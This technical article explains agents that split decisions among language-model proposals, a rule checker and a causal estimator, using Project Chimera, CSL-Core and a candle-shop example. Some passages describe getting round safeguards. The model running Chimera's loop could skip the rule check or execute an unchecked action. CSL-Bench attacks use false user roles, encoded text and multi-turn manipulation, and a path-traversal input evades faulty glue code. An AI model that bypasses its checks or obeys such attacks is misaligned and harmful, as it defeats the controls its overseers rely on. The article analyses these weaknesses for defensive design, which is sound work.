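# Agents that combine language-model proposals, symbolic safety rules and causal effect estimates

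## The three components and the decision loop

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, usually calls to software tools, and receives the results. An online shop might use one to set the price of its candles every Monday. The model receives last week's sales figures and chooses a new price, which the surrounding program posts on the site. No rule keeps the price above what the candles cost, and the model has no measured estimate of how many customers a higher price would drive away. Some designers therefore divide the decision among three components. The language model only suggests prices, an ordinary program checks each suggestion against written rules, and a causal model estimates how each permitted price would affect sales and profit. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) combines all three in Project Chimera, a system that runs a simulated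 shop.

A tool call turns the model's text into an action. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the function name `set_price` with the argument 12. The surrounding program runs the function and appends the result to the text that the model processes next. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that there is no standard definition of an AI agent. They study language models that use tools in this way and decide for themselves when to call a tool, which one to call, and with what arguments.

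The three-part design puts a barrier between the request and the function. What the model writes is now only a proposal, a candidate action that the program has not yet carried out (some papers call it a hypothesis). A rule is a condition on state and action that a program can evaluate as true or false. "The price is at least the unit cost" is a rule, while "treat customers fairly" is not one until somebody defines fairness in terms of quantities the program can read. The rule checker, which some papers call a guardian or a symbolic guardrail, tests proposals against the rules. The effect estimator predicts how outcomes would change if the agent took a given action. In outline:

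```
every week:
    state     = observe()                  # season, current price, last sales
    proposals = propose(state, goal)       # language model
    permitted = [a in proposals where check(a, state)]       # rule checker
    if permitted is empty: propose again, or take a default action
    effects   = [estimate(a, state) for a in permitted]      # effect estimator
    action    = select(permitted, effects)
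    result    = act(action)
    record(state, action, result)
```

Suppose the candles cost the shop 2 dollars each and the model proposes prices of 12 dollars, 10 dollars, and 1.50 to clear old stock. The checker evaluates "1.50 is at least 2", gets false, and blocks that proposal. It can either reject the price, so that the model has to propose another, or repair it by changing it to a permitted price, here 2 dollars. The estimator then attaches an expected profit to each remaining price, the program puts the chosen one on the site, and the week's outcome is added to the records that the estimator will later learn from.

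This outline leaves open what runs the loop and how `select` works. If an ordinary program runs the loop, every proposal must pass `check` before it reaches `act`. If the language model runs it and calls the checker as a tool, the model may skip the call or change the price afterward, so the rules are enforced only if a program also checks the final action. For `select`, picking the highest expected profit is simple, but once the estimates cover both profit and customers' trust, somebody has to decide how much profit a given loss of trust is worth, because neither the rules nor the estimates determine that.

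### What each part can do alone

The language model can suggest actions that no programmer had to list beforehand, such as a bundle with matches, a discount for returning customers or a threshold for free delivery. It cannot guarantee that its suggestions will follow the shop's rules. In τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but a shop owner still could not rule out a sale below cost.

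Rules can exclude an action, but they don't rank the actions they allow. If 10 and 12 dollars both pass, the checker returns "true" for both. Akarlar says his own rule checker "can prevent bad actions but cannot suggest good ones".

The effect estimator supplies the missing ranking, but it needs candidate actions to rank. For a single price, a program could supply them without a language model, and probably do it better, by listing every price from 2 to 20 dollars in steps of ten cents. The language model is useful when an action combines price, advertising, wording and timing, because there are then too many options to list. The rules are still necessary with a good estimator, because its estimates are weakest for actions the shop has rarely tried, which are often the ones the rules forbid. Some limits, such as a legal cap on a price, also apply however profitable it would be to break them.

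Even if a rule checks every action, a sequence of permitted actions can break an invariant, which is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre. For the shop, the invariant might be that the price never falls below 2 dollars. Suppose the only rule forbids cutting the price by more than half in one week. Starting from 10 dollars, three permitted cuts bring the price to 5, then 2.50, then 1.25 dollars, which breaks the invariant. To establish an invariant, designers have to show that no sequence of permitted actions breaks it, which requires an argument about all reachable states rather than a test of the current one.

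### Observing and intervening

The estimator has to estimate a causal effect that sales records do not show directly. In an invented example, holidays raised demand in 20 of the past 40 weeks. The shop's manager usually charged 12 dollars in the busy weeks and 10 in the quiet ones.

| | Weeks at 10 dollars | Candles sold per week | Weeks at 12 dollars | Candles sold per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
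| Busy weeks | 4 | 200 | 16 | 170 |
| Quiet weeks | 16 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| All weeks | 20 | 120 | 20 | 148 |

In the bottom row, the higher price goes with 28 more candles sold a week. Yet the shop sold fewer candles at the higher price in both busy and quiet weeks. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem with air fares in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*. Fares are high around holidays because demand is high, so a naive reading of the data would suggest that more expensive tickets sell better.

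The season here is a confounder: it influences both the action (the price) and the outcome (the sales), and so distorts a naive comparison. An intervention removes that influence. The notation do(a) means setting the action to a by choice, whatever the season would have suggested, as opposed to observing that it happened to be a. To find what do(12 dollars) would bring about, one weights the two seasons by how often they occur, half and half, and not by how often the manager happened to charge 12 dollars in them. That gives 0.5 × 170 + 0.5 × 60 = 115 candles, against 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 for do(10 dollars). The causal effect of the higher price is the difference between the two interventions, a loss of 35 candles a week where the records seemed to promise a gain of 28. In general form, write a for the action, Y for the outcome, Z for the confounder, E for an average and P(z) for the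 share of all cases in which Z has the value z. Then:

$$E[Y \mid do(a)] = \sum_{z} P(z)\, E[Y \mid a, z]$$

The formula holds only if nothing in Z is a consequence of the action and Z blocks every path by which some other cause could link the action and the outcome. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) takes this condition from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs.

The difference changes which price the shop should choose. Based on the raw records and a unit cost of 2 dollars, the expected weekly profit is 1,480 dollars at the higher price and 960 at the lower one. Under intervention the figures are 1,150 and 1,200, so an agent that relied on the records and fixed the price at 12 dollars would earn 50 dollars a week less than at the lower price. It could do better still by checking the state first, since the higher price earns 100 dollars more than the lower one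 in a busy week and 200 less in a quiet one. An agent that decides week by week needs these conditional average treatment effects, which are the average changes in outcome that an action causes among cases in a given state.

The same thing happens in real records. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) recounts a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better anyway. Surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). Applying the formula above to these patients gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure, nearly the reverse of the raw figures. Bottou and colleagues warn that such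 a correction is reliable only if it covers every confounder, including those nobody thought to record. They recommend randomizing instead. If a shop set its price by coin flip for some weeks, the price would no longer depend on the season or on any confounder the shop did not know about, but the shop would charge the worse price about half the time.

### Rules evaluated by a program, and rules judged by a model

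Many systems use a second language model to judge whether the first one's action looks acceptable, instead of a program that evaluates formulas. Hong and colleagues call the program symbolic and deductive, because its verdict follows from the rule and the inputs, and the judging model neural and inductive, because it generalizes from examples it has seen. If the program compares price with cost before every change, one can establish by reading the code that no price below the recorded cost gets through. With a judging model, one can only measure how often it errs on test cases. Hong and colleagues point out that the same weakness returns when a language model writes the rules or helps to execute them, even if the rest of the checker is ordinary code.

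Still, a deductive verdict shows only whether a proposal satisfies the rule as written, given the state the system recorded. If the supplier has raised the cost to 3 dollars but the database still holds 2, a rule against selling below cost will pass a price of 2.50. Many requirements, such as "the advertisement must not mislead", cannot be written as formulas, and a model's judgment may be the only automatic check available for them. For this reason, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, accept models as critics of style and preference, but not as certifiers of correctness. When they let GPT-4 criticize its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, results got worse, because it failed to recognize correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. Current models surely judge better than GPT-4 did, but their verdicts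 are still inductive rather than deductive, whatever their error rate.

### Earlier work on the parts

None of the three components is new. Attempts to combine neural networks with explicit rules go back at least to the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system of 1994 inserted logical rules into a neural network and later extracted rules from it. The closest earlier work to the rule checker is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues built on a proposal by Bloem and others and added a "shield" to the learner. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or checks the choice and corrects it if it is unsafe. They compute the shield in advance from a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment, so it can account for danger several steps ahead. For example, a car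 heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while each movement still looks harmless.

Planning researchers applied the same division to language models in 2024. In the LLM-Modulo framework of Kambhampati and colleagues, the language model proposes a complete plan, and external critics test it and return any faults so that the model can try again. The framework is sound, meaning that any plan it outputs is correct by the critics' standards, but it finds a correct plan only if the model proposes one. GPT-4 alone produced valid plans only about 12% of the time. With feedback from VAL, a program that validates plans, the language model's success rate on a block-stacking task rose to 82% within fifteen rounds, but it reached only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

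Recent results contradict the "can't plan" in that title. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated planning tasks without any tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the names in the tasks were scrambled. External tools now help some models much more than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a pipeline based on PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, on the benchmark PlanBench. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success from 76.6% to 91.6%, but changed Gemini-3-flash's by only 0.1 percentage points. Corrêa and colleagues still checked every plan with VAL, because a language model doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid or that it will find a plan when one exists. The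 argument for an external checker now rests more on the need to verify a strong planner's output than on the need to compensate for a weak planner.

In 2012 Bottou and colleagues used causal estimation to predict, from existing logs, the effects of changes to the Bing search engine's advertising system. A live experiment would typically have taken a couple of months. In 2016 Hartford and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the effect of prices from records with hidden confounders. Their method relies on a factor such as fuel cost, which affects demand for flights only by changing air fares. Akarlar observes that researchers have mostly used causal methods offline, to analyse data or to train agents that then act without consulting a causal model.

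His own proposal was to consult one before every action. In September 2025, a month before the paper, he described Project Chimera on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, as a single decision loop. In this loop, language models generate hypotheses, symbolic rules cover safety and domain constraints, and causal inference estimates the true impact. He wrote that in long simulations the combination seemed to preserve profit and trust better than agents missing some of the parts, though he was still refining the architecture and benchmarks. He asked readers which design choices had worked for them, how to measure the quality of an agent's reasoning beyond predictive accuracy, and what pitfalls to expect when mixing symbolic rules with generative models.

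## Chimera's weekly decision and its rule checker

In the version Akarlar published in October 2025, Chimera runs a simulated online shop for 52 weeks. Each unit costs the shop 50 dollars. Each week, the agent receives the current price, sales volume, advertising spending, season and brand trust, then sets the price and the advertising budget. Brand trust is a score of customers' goodwill with a maximum of 1. It starts at 0.7, and demand rises and falls with it.

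The language model is GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Near zero, the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer, and Akarlar chose a high value because he did not want the agent to settle into one habitual move. The prompt asks the model to maximize long-term profit and brand trust, and it lays down four phases:

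1. The model writes three different proposals, for example a moderate price cut with more advertising, a deep discount with very little, and no change at all.
2. It calls a function named `check_business_rules` on each of them.
3. For each proposal that passes, it calls `estimate_profit_impact`, which returns a predicted change in profit and in trust.
4. It picks the proposal with the best balance of the two and carries it out.

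Akarlar requires three proposals so that the model does not just return its first plausible idea. With the extra calls, a decision took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for GPT-4o alone, but the delay hardly matters for a price that changes once a week.

### The rules

The rule checker, which Akarlar calls the Guardian, is ordinary code with a short list of rules. The last column of the table shows what each rule permits if the current price is 110 dollars and the shop spent 1,000 dollars on advertising last week.

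| Rule | Limit | Permitted next week (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor | at least 1.1 times the unit cost | 55 or more |
| Margin | at least 15% | 57.50 or more |
| Price cap | at most 150 dollars | 150 or less |
| Weekly price change | from -40% to +50% | 66 to 165 |
| Advertising budget | at most 5,000 dollars a week | 5,000 or less |
| Increase in advertising | at most 1,000 dollars a week | 2,000 or less |

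Together they leave the agent any price from 66 to 150 dollars and any advertising budget up to 2,000.

The lower limit on the price is less definite than it appears in the table, because the paper's results section gives it as both 57.50 and 59 dollars. The two figures probably come from different definitions of a 15% margin. Adding 15% to the unit cost of 50 dollars gives 57.50, while a profit equal to 15% of the selling price requires a price of 50 / 0.85, or 58.82. The description of the formal specification mentions only the unit cost and a 1% buffer, which would give a limit of 50.50 if taken literally. The examples below use 57.50.

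### Rejection and repair

The paper describes two ways of handling a forbidden proposal. In its account of the control flow, the agent discards the proposal and replaces it. Elsewhere, Akarlar presents repair as the feature that distinguishes Chimera from earlier combinations of neural networks and rules. The Guardian has a function for each. `validate_action` checks whether a proposal is valid and returns any rules it breaks, while `repair_action` returns the nearest permitted action and a note of what it changed. For instance, if the model proposes a 60% price rise, `repair_action` returns a 50% rise.

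Repair produces a permitted action in one step, whereas a model that has to try again may propose another forbidden action. But the model never proposed the repaired action, which may be a bad one even if it is close to the proposal. The program has to repair a proposal before the estimator evaluates it, because otherwise the prediction would describe an action that the shop won't take.

Finding the nearest permitted action is easy in this shop because each rule limits either the price or the advertising budget, so the program can correct them separately. A rule that linked the two, such as a joint budget for discounts and advertising, would make the search harder.

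### One decision at a price of 110 dollars

Suppose the price is 110 dollars and GPT-4o makes three proposals. Proposal A cuts the price by 45%, proposal B raises it by 5%, and proposal C keeps it and spends 500 dollars more on advertising.

Proposal A would cut the price to 60.50 dollars, which is above the floor and breaks only the limit on weekly price changes. If the program rejects A, the model writes a replacement. If the program repairs A, it becomes a 40% cut to 66 dollars. The repaired cut satisfies every rule but would probably still be a mistake, because the shop would earn 16 dollars per unit instead of 60 and would have to sell 3.75 times as many units to make the same gross profit. The simulator's price elasticity is 1.2, meaning that a 1% price cut raises unit sales by about 1.2%. If that relationship also holds for large cuts, the shop would sell about 1.8 times as many units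 and lose roughly half its gross profit, leaving aside any effect on trust.

For B, suppose the estimator returns the sample output printed in the paper, which is a gain of 2,840 dollars in profit and a loss of 0.012 in trust. For C, suppose it predicts a gain of 1,500 dollars and of 0.004 in trust (these two numbers are invented). B is better for profit and C for trust. Chimera has a parameter for weighing the two, the trust multiplier, which converts changes in trust into dollars. Write ΔP for the predicted change in profit, ΔT for the predicted change in trust and m for the dollar value of a full point of trust. The value of a proposal is then

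$$V = \Delta P + m\,\Delta T$$

| | A point of trust is worth 50,000 dollars | A point of trust is worth 150,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal B | 2,840 - 600 = 2,240 | 2,840 - 1,800 = 1,040 |
| Proposal C | 1,500 + 200 = 1,700 | 1,500 + 600 = 2,100 |

B is better at the lower valuation and C at the higher one. The two are equal at 1,340 / 0.016, or 83,750 dollars per point. A shop could partly estimate the right valuation by measuring how much later profit a point of trust brings in, but the owner still has to decide how many years ahead to count.

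Akarlar ran the shop for a simulated year at each of five valuations between 50,000 and 300,000 dollars, without changing the prompt. Between the lowest and highest valuations, profit fell from 2.22 million to 2.08 million dollars and final trust rose from 0.835 to 0.846, as expected. The settings in between don't fit this pattern. At 150,000 dollars, the shop had the lowest profit (1.97 million) and the lowest trust (0.769) of the five. Akarlar places all five settings near the curve of best possible trade-offs, but the 150,000-dollar setting can't belong there, because every other setting did better on both measures. Each setting was run only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so chance may explain much of the difference.

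It is also unclear how the multiplier affects the decision. An ordinary program would do the calculation above, but in Chimera the language model makes the selection, and the prompt does not specify how to balance profit and trust. The estimator's sample output lists the two predictions separately, each with a confidence score, with no combined value. GPT-4o could therefore choose B even when the owner's valuation favours C.

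### What the formal check proves

Akarlar calls the Guardian formally verified. He described its behaviour in TLA+ (Temporal Logic of Actions), a language for specifying a system as a set of states and the steps between them. He then checked the specification with TLC, a program that starts from an initial state, takes every possible step from it and tests each resulting state against the invariants. TLC repeats this from each new state until none are left. Writing and verifying the specification took about 40 hours.

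The specification lists four invariants:

- The price is at or above the floor, including a 1% buffer for rounding errors.
- The price is at most 150 dollars.
- The advertising budget is at most 5,000 dollars.
- The advertising budget is at most 1,000 dollars above the previous week's.

In each of the 52 weeks, TLC could choose among four price changes (-50%, 0%, +20% and +60%) and six advertising budgets (0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 dollars), which makes 24 combinations. The largest cut and the largest rise exceed the weekly limits, so the repair function has something to correct. For prices, it works in this order:

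```
change = proposed change, clipped to between -40% and +50%
price  = current price + current price * change
if price > 150:    price = 150
if price < floor:  price = floor
```

The four price changes take a price of 110 dollars to 66, 110, 132 or 150 dollars. The last would be 165 without the cap. If the price goes to 66, the next week's options are 57.50, 66, 79.20 and 99. The lowest is the floor, because another 40% cut would go below it.

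TLC checked 174,268,417 states, 7,639,419 of them distinct, and found no violation. The totals fit a search from a single starting state, because 24 steps from each of 7,261,184 states, plus the starting state, gives exactly 174,268,417. The remaining distinct states would be those of the final week, after which the search stops.

A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion about the price. Whatever the model proposes, the comparison with the cap brings the price to 150 dollars or less, and the comparison with the floor then raises it to the floor if it is lower. This cannot push the price back over the cap as long as the floor is below 150 dollars. The argument covers every possible proposal, while TLC tried only four price changes. None of the six advertising budgets TLC tried exceeds 5,000 dollars, so it never tested whether the repair function would reduce a budget of, say, 8,000.

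The check therefore shows that the repair function, as specified, keeps the four invariants, but not that the running code, which is a separate program, matches the specification.

The check also cannot establish that these are the right rules. None covers trust, for example, and they allow the agent to set prices of $150, $90, $135 and $81 in four successive weeks. Each change is within the limits, but customers would probably find the shop erratic.

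### When two rules conflict

The limit on weekly price changes is not among the four invariants, and the repair function can break it. Suppose the price has fallen to 35 dollars, below the unit cost of 50, and the model proposes a rise of 60%. The repair function first reduces the rise to 50%, which gives 52.50 dollars. That is still below the price floor of 57.50, so the function then sets the price to the floor, a rise of 64%. No price could have satisfied both rules, and the function breaks the weekly limit rather than the floor only because it applies the floor last.

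This is probably the right outcome for a shop that loses 15 dollars on every sale, but it depends on the order of a few lines of code. Akarlar mentions ranking the rules as future work. He also suggests replacing the repair function with a solver that looks for the least bad action when no action satisfies every rule.

The conflict cannot arise while the price is already between the floor and the cap and the unit cost stays the same. In that case only a price cut can end below the floor, and moving the price up to the floor just makes the cut smaller. Trouble starts when the price begins outside the range, or when the range itself moves. (The paper gives the shop's starting price as 10 dollars, which would cause the conflict in the first week, but this is probably a misprint for 100.)

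A real supplier could change the shop's unit cost overnight, which would move the permitted price range. Suppose the shop charges 60 dollars and its unit cost jumps from 50 to 90. The price floor rises to 103.50 dollars, but the largest permitted increase only brings the price to 90. If the unit cost went above about 130 dollars, the floor would exceed the cap of 150, and the repair function would set a price above the cap. TLC could have found both problems if the specification had let the cost vary and had included the price-change limit as an invariant. A shield like those of Alshiekh and colleagues would avoid the first problem by keeping the price high enough in advance that one permitted increase could reach the new floor after any cost rise the designers had allowed for.

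### If the model skips the check

The proof covers only actions that reach the repair function. GPT-4o runs the loop and, by Akarlar's description, "must deliberately invoke" the rule check, so it could skip the call or carry out a different action from the one it checked. The proof therefore does not establish Akarlar's conclusion that Chimera cannot make certain mistakes "regardless of what the LLM proposes". He makes a similar objection to agents that do their calculations in the text they write, because the model might skip a calculation.

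In the paper's control flow, Chimera executes the selected action without a final call to `repair_action`. In the comparison agent with rules but no estimator, the Guardian validates the model's action and repairs it if necessary, which is closer to what the guarantee requires.

A month before the paper, aytuakarlar (2025) announced version 1.2 of Chimera in *Show HN* and listed "Mandatory Rule Validation" among its new features, explaining that it ensures all hypotheses comply with the business constraints. This describes a check on the proposals, but doesn't establish whether the program also checks the action the model finally chooses. Chimera's zero violations in the paper's benchmark don't settle this either, because the result would be the same whether the program enforced the rules or the model called the check every week.

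### CSL-Core

The Guardian's successor takes the decision to run the check away from the model. CSL-Core, short for Chimera Specification Language, is an open-source language for writing rules, together with a program that enforces them. Its package page states that it supplies all the safety policies in version 1.7.0 of Chimera, a later version than the one in the paper. Each rule consists of a condition after the word WHEN and a requirement after the word THEN. Two of Chimera's price rules could look like this, with the floor rounded up to whole dollars:

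```
DOMAIN Shop {
  VARIABLES {
    tool: {"set_price", "set_advertising"}
    price: 0..500
    last_price: 0..500
  }
  STATE_CONSTRAINT price_floor {
    WHEN tool == "set_price"
    THEN price >= 58
  }
  STATE_CONSTRAINT largest_rise {
    WHEN tool == "set_price"
    THEN price <= last_price * 1.5
  }
}
```

Before the rules take effect, Microsoft's theorem prover Z3 checks them for logical faults. According to the introduction to CSL-Core, it looks for rules that contradict each other under the same condition, such as when one requires a value below 100 and another a value above 200. It also looks for rules that can never apply and rules that another rule makes obsolete. A set of rules with a contradiction does not compile, although CSL-Core's syntax specification includes a setting that turns off the Z3 check.

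The two price rules above would probably pass despite the conflict described earlier, because they conflict only when the last price is below about 38.67 dollars. When the last price is 110 dollars, for example, many new prices satisfy both. To find the conflict, the prover would have to check whether every possible last price leaves at least one permitted new price, and that is not one of the three tests in the introduction. Newer versions of CSL-Core have an optional TLA+ stage that shows which states each rule blocks, so a developer might notice the problem there.

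If the conflict did occur, the guard would block the forbidden call rather than repair it as Chimera does. Blocking an action protects the shop only if leaving things as they are is safe. At a last price of 35 dollars, the guard would block every new price, and the shop would keep selling below cost until a person intervened.

The more important change from Chimera's published design is that a function called `guard_tools` wraps the agent's tools, so that CSL-Core checks every call before the tool runs. The model does not have to request the check and cannot bypass it as long as the developer has wrapped every tool. By default, a blocked call raises an error, which prevents the agent from continuing as if the call had succeeded. The surrounding program also supplies facts such as the user's role, so the rules for ordinary users still apply to a customer who persuades the model that he is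 an administrator.

Developers can deliberately weaken this protection by setting the guard to only warn about violations or log them. They can also weaken it by accident, through mistakes in the code that translates a tool call into the values that the rules refer to. The CSL-Core documentation acknowledges this risk: "The policy is proven, the glue code is not." It gives the example of a request to write to the file `/srv/app/../etc/passwd`. The path begins with the folder `/srv/app`, but the two dots lead back out of it. If a rule allows the agent to write only inside that folder, and the translating code checks only the beginning of the path, the rule will allow a call that it should block. Newer versions include a test that tries many such tricks, along with missing values and values of the wrong type. Unlike a proof, the test can miss tricks that its designers did not include.

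The published performance figures are the developer's own. CSL-Core's *CSL-Bench* (2026) uses a single payment policy, under which ordinary users may transfer up to 1,000 dollars and administrators up to 100,000. In February 2026 the developer put this policy in the prompts of four language models and tried 22 attacks on them, three times each. The attacks included false information about the user, encoded text and manipulation over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 19 of the 22, GPT-4o 15, Gemini 2.0 Flash 11 and GPT-4.1 10. Three attacks succeeded against all four models. CSL-Core blocked all 22, taking less than a millisecond on average. CSL-Core and the four models all accepted the 15 legitimate transactions.

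The perfect score follows almost directly from the design. A program that compares an amount with 1,000 does not interpret the attacker's message, so it gives the right answer whenever it receives the true amount and role. The four models were not the strongest available at the time, and newer ones might block more of the attacks. A shop owner considering the guard would learn more from a test of how often the translating code passes on a wrong amount or role, and a benchmark with one simple policy and two limits reveals little about that.

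## Chimera's causal estimator and how such estimates go wrong

Chimera's causal estimator predicts the effects of the proposals that pass the rules. For an action a in a state s, Akarlar defines the quantity to estimate as

$$\tau(a, s) = E[Y \mid do(a), s] - E[Y \mid do(a_0), s]$$

The reference action a₀ is to change nothing, and the outcome Y is either profit or trust. For example, if the price is 110 dollars in spring and trust is 0.7, the profit effect of a 5% price rise is how much more the shop would earn on average with the rise than if it changed nothing.

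Akarlar trained the estimator on 25,000 simulated episodes before the agent made its first decision. Each record holds the starting conditions (price, trust, advertising and season), the action taken, and the resulting changes in profit and trust. He used CausalForestDML, from Microsoft's open-source package EconML. It combines double machine learning, which removes the influence of recorded confounders, with a causal forest, which lets the effect vary between states.

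### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from two equations. Write A for the action, S for the recorded state and Y for the outcome:

$$Y = \theta A + g(S) + U$$

$$A = m(S) + V$$

The number θ is the effect of one unit of action. The function g(S) is the state's contribution to the outcome regardless of the action, and m(S) is the average action in that state. U and V are noise terms that average zero in every state. The second equation describes the confounding. In the candle shop, m(S) is higher in busy weeks.

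The aim is to find θ without knowing the shape of g. Averaging the first equation over all cases in the same state gives E[Y | S] = θm(S) + g(S). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

$$Y - E[Y \mid S] = \theta\,(A - m(S)) + U$$

The left side is the outcome's residual, the amount by which it differed from what is usual in that state. The bracket on the right is the action's residual. One therefore trains one model to predict the outcome from the state and another to predict the action from the state, subtracts both predictions, and regresses the outcome residuals on the action residuals. With a tilde for residuals, the estimate is

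$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{A}_i \tilde{Y}_i}{\sum_i \tilde{A}_i^2}$$

The candle shop's 40 weeks of data are enough to do this by hand. Busy weeks had an average price of $11.60 and average sales of 176 candles, compared with $10.40 and 92 candles in quiet weeks.

| | Weeks | Price minus seasonal average | Sales minus seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, 10 dollars | 4 | -1.60 | +24 |
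| Busy, 12 dollars | 16 | +0.40 | -6 |
| Quiet, 10 dollars | 16 | -0.40 | +8 |
| Quiet, 12 dollars | 4 | +1.60 | -32 |

Over the 40 weeks, the products of the residuals add up to -448 and the squared price residuals to 25.6. The estimate is -448 / 25.6, or -17.5 candles per dollar. For a 2-dollar increase, that is -35 candles, which matches the result from the adjustment formula.

Seasonal averages were good enough as models here because the state had only two values. Chimera's state has several continuous variables, so it needs machine-learned models, which make errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the effect estimate is biased if we learn only g, subtract it from the outcome and regress the rest on the action. Learning methods smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which makes the estimate of g systematically wrong in places. Because the action also depends on the state,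 the regression counts part of that error as an effect of the action.

With residuals on both sides, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. According to EconML's guide *Orthogonal/Double Machine Learning*, it is enough for each error to shrink with the fourth root of the number of records. With 10,000 records, each error would be very roughly a tenth and their product a hundredth, which is about as large as the sampling noise that would remain even with perfect models.

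A flexible model can also memorize part of the noise in the weeks it was trained on, which distorts the residuals for those weeks. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the records in two, training the models on one half, computing residuals for the other half, and then swapping the halves. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues with a deliberately overfitted model, splitting removed a clear bias in the estimate.

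### How a causal forest varies the effect

A single θ would estimate that the candle shop sells 17.5 fewer candles a week for each extra dollar in price, all year round. Estimating θ separately for each season from the same residuals gives 15 fewer candles in busy weeks and 20 fewer in quiet ones. With continuous variables such as trust, nobody knows in advance where to divide the records, so a causal forest searches for the divisions.

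Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, build a causal forest from decision trees. A tree splits the records by conditions on the state, such as "trust is below 0.6", and then splits each group again. It stops at small groups, called leaves, whose members are so alike that they can be treated as a small randomized experiment. For an action that the shop either takes or doesn't, the effect in a leaf is the average outcome with the action minus the average without it. The algorithm picks the splits that make the effects differ most between groups. Since a single tree depends heavily on which records it is grown on, the forest averages many trees, each grown on a random subsample.

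A search for large differences will also find differences that are only noise. Wager and Athey therefore require "honest" trees. In their main version, half of a tree's records determine the splits and the other half supply the estimates in the leaves. CausalForestDML grows 100 honest trees by default. It performs the residual regression locally instead of taking the difference between averages, so it can handle continuous actions such as a percentage change in price.

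EconML lets the effect vary freely with the state but multiplies it by the size of the action, so in any given state it treats a price cut as having exactly the opposite effect of an equally large rise. Profit in Chimera's shop doesn't behave like this. With a unit cost of $50 and a constant price elasticity of 1.2, raising the price from $110 to $150 increases gross profit by about 15%, while lowering it to $70 reduces gross profit by about 43%. A developer could remove this constraint by adding the square of the price change as a second action variable. Akarlar does not report how he encoded the actions.

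### Instruments and confidence scores

According to Akarlar, the estimator isolates causal effects by accounting for season and trust and using "instrumental variable-style techniques". An instrument is a factor that affects the outcome only through the action, such as fuel costs in Hartford and colleagues' work. It works even when some confounders are missing from the records.

CausalForestDML has no input for an instrument. EconML's *Forest Based Estimators* says the method requires the data to contain every variable that could have affected both action and outcome, and EconML covers instruments in a separate chapter. Forests that use instruments are the main application in *Generalized Random Forests* (2016), on which EconML's forest is based, but the user has to supply the instrument. Akarlar's phrase may come from an algebraic resemblance. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that their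 estimator can be read as an instrumental-variable estimator with the action's residual as the instrument. That residual is a valid instrument only if no unrecorded confounder influences it, so the resemblance offers no extra protection against unrecorded confounders.

Akarlar also calls the estimator doubly robust, a term for methods that still give the right answer if one of their two models is wrong. EconML provides a doubly robust estimate in this class only for average effects, and only if the actions are categories, which percentage price changes are not.

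Chimera's estimator attaches a confidence score to each prediction, 0.83 for profit and 0.91 for trust in the sample output. Akarlar derives the scores from out-of-bag predictions, in which a forest makes its prediction for a record by averaging only the trees that were not trained on that record. If the forest predicts sales, comparing these predictions with actual sales is a fair test of its accuracy. Causal effects cannot be checked this way, because nobody can observe what a shop that raised its price would have earned in the same week without the rise. Wager and Athey conclude that causal effects cannot, in general, be tested directly on held-out data, and they rely on statistical theory to judge the error.

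*Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) explains that the grf software package uses out-of-bag predictions to compute the residuals for its causal forests. The accuracy of these predictions measures how well the first models predict profit or price, but a model can predict profit well and still be wrong about how a price change affects it. CausalForestDML has a better measure of uncertainty built in, a confidence interval computed from the disagreement between small groups of trees. With an interval of 900 to 4,800 dollars instead of 0.83, the shop could judge whether a loss is plausible.

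Even a correct interval covers only the noise from limited data. If an unrecorded confounder distorts the estimate, more records narrow the interval around the wrong number. Microsoft warns EconML's users that an estimate is causal only if the method's assumptions hold, and that these are often hard to test.

The assumptions may well have held in the 25,000 simulated episodes. If a program drew the actions at random, nothing could have confounded them, though Akarlar does not describe how they were chosen. The assumptions are less likely to hold for a shop that trains an estimator on its own agent's decisions, because the language model, the rules and earlier estimates all influence which records exist.

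### Context that the model read and nobody recorded

Suppose the shop's agent reads trade news and tends to raise the price when a rival runs out of stock. Stock-outs happen in half of all weeks, and each one adds 4,000 dollars to the shop's profit because the rival's customers come over. The agent raises the price in 80% of stock-out weeks and 20% of other weeks, and each increase actually lowers profit by 1,000 dollars. The estimator's records don't include the news.

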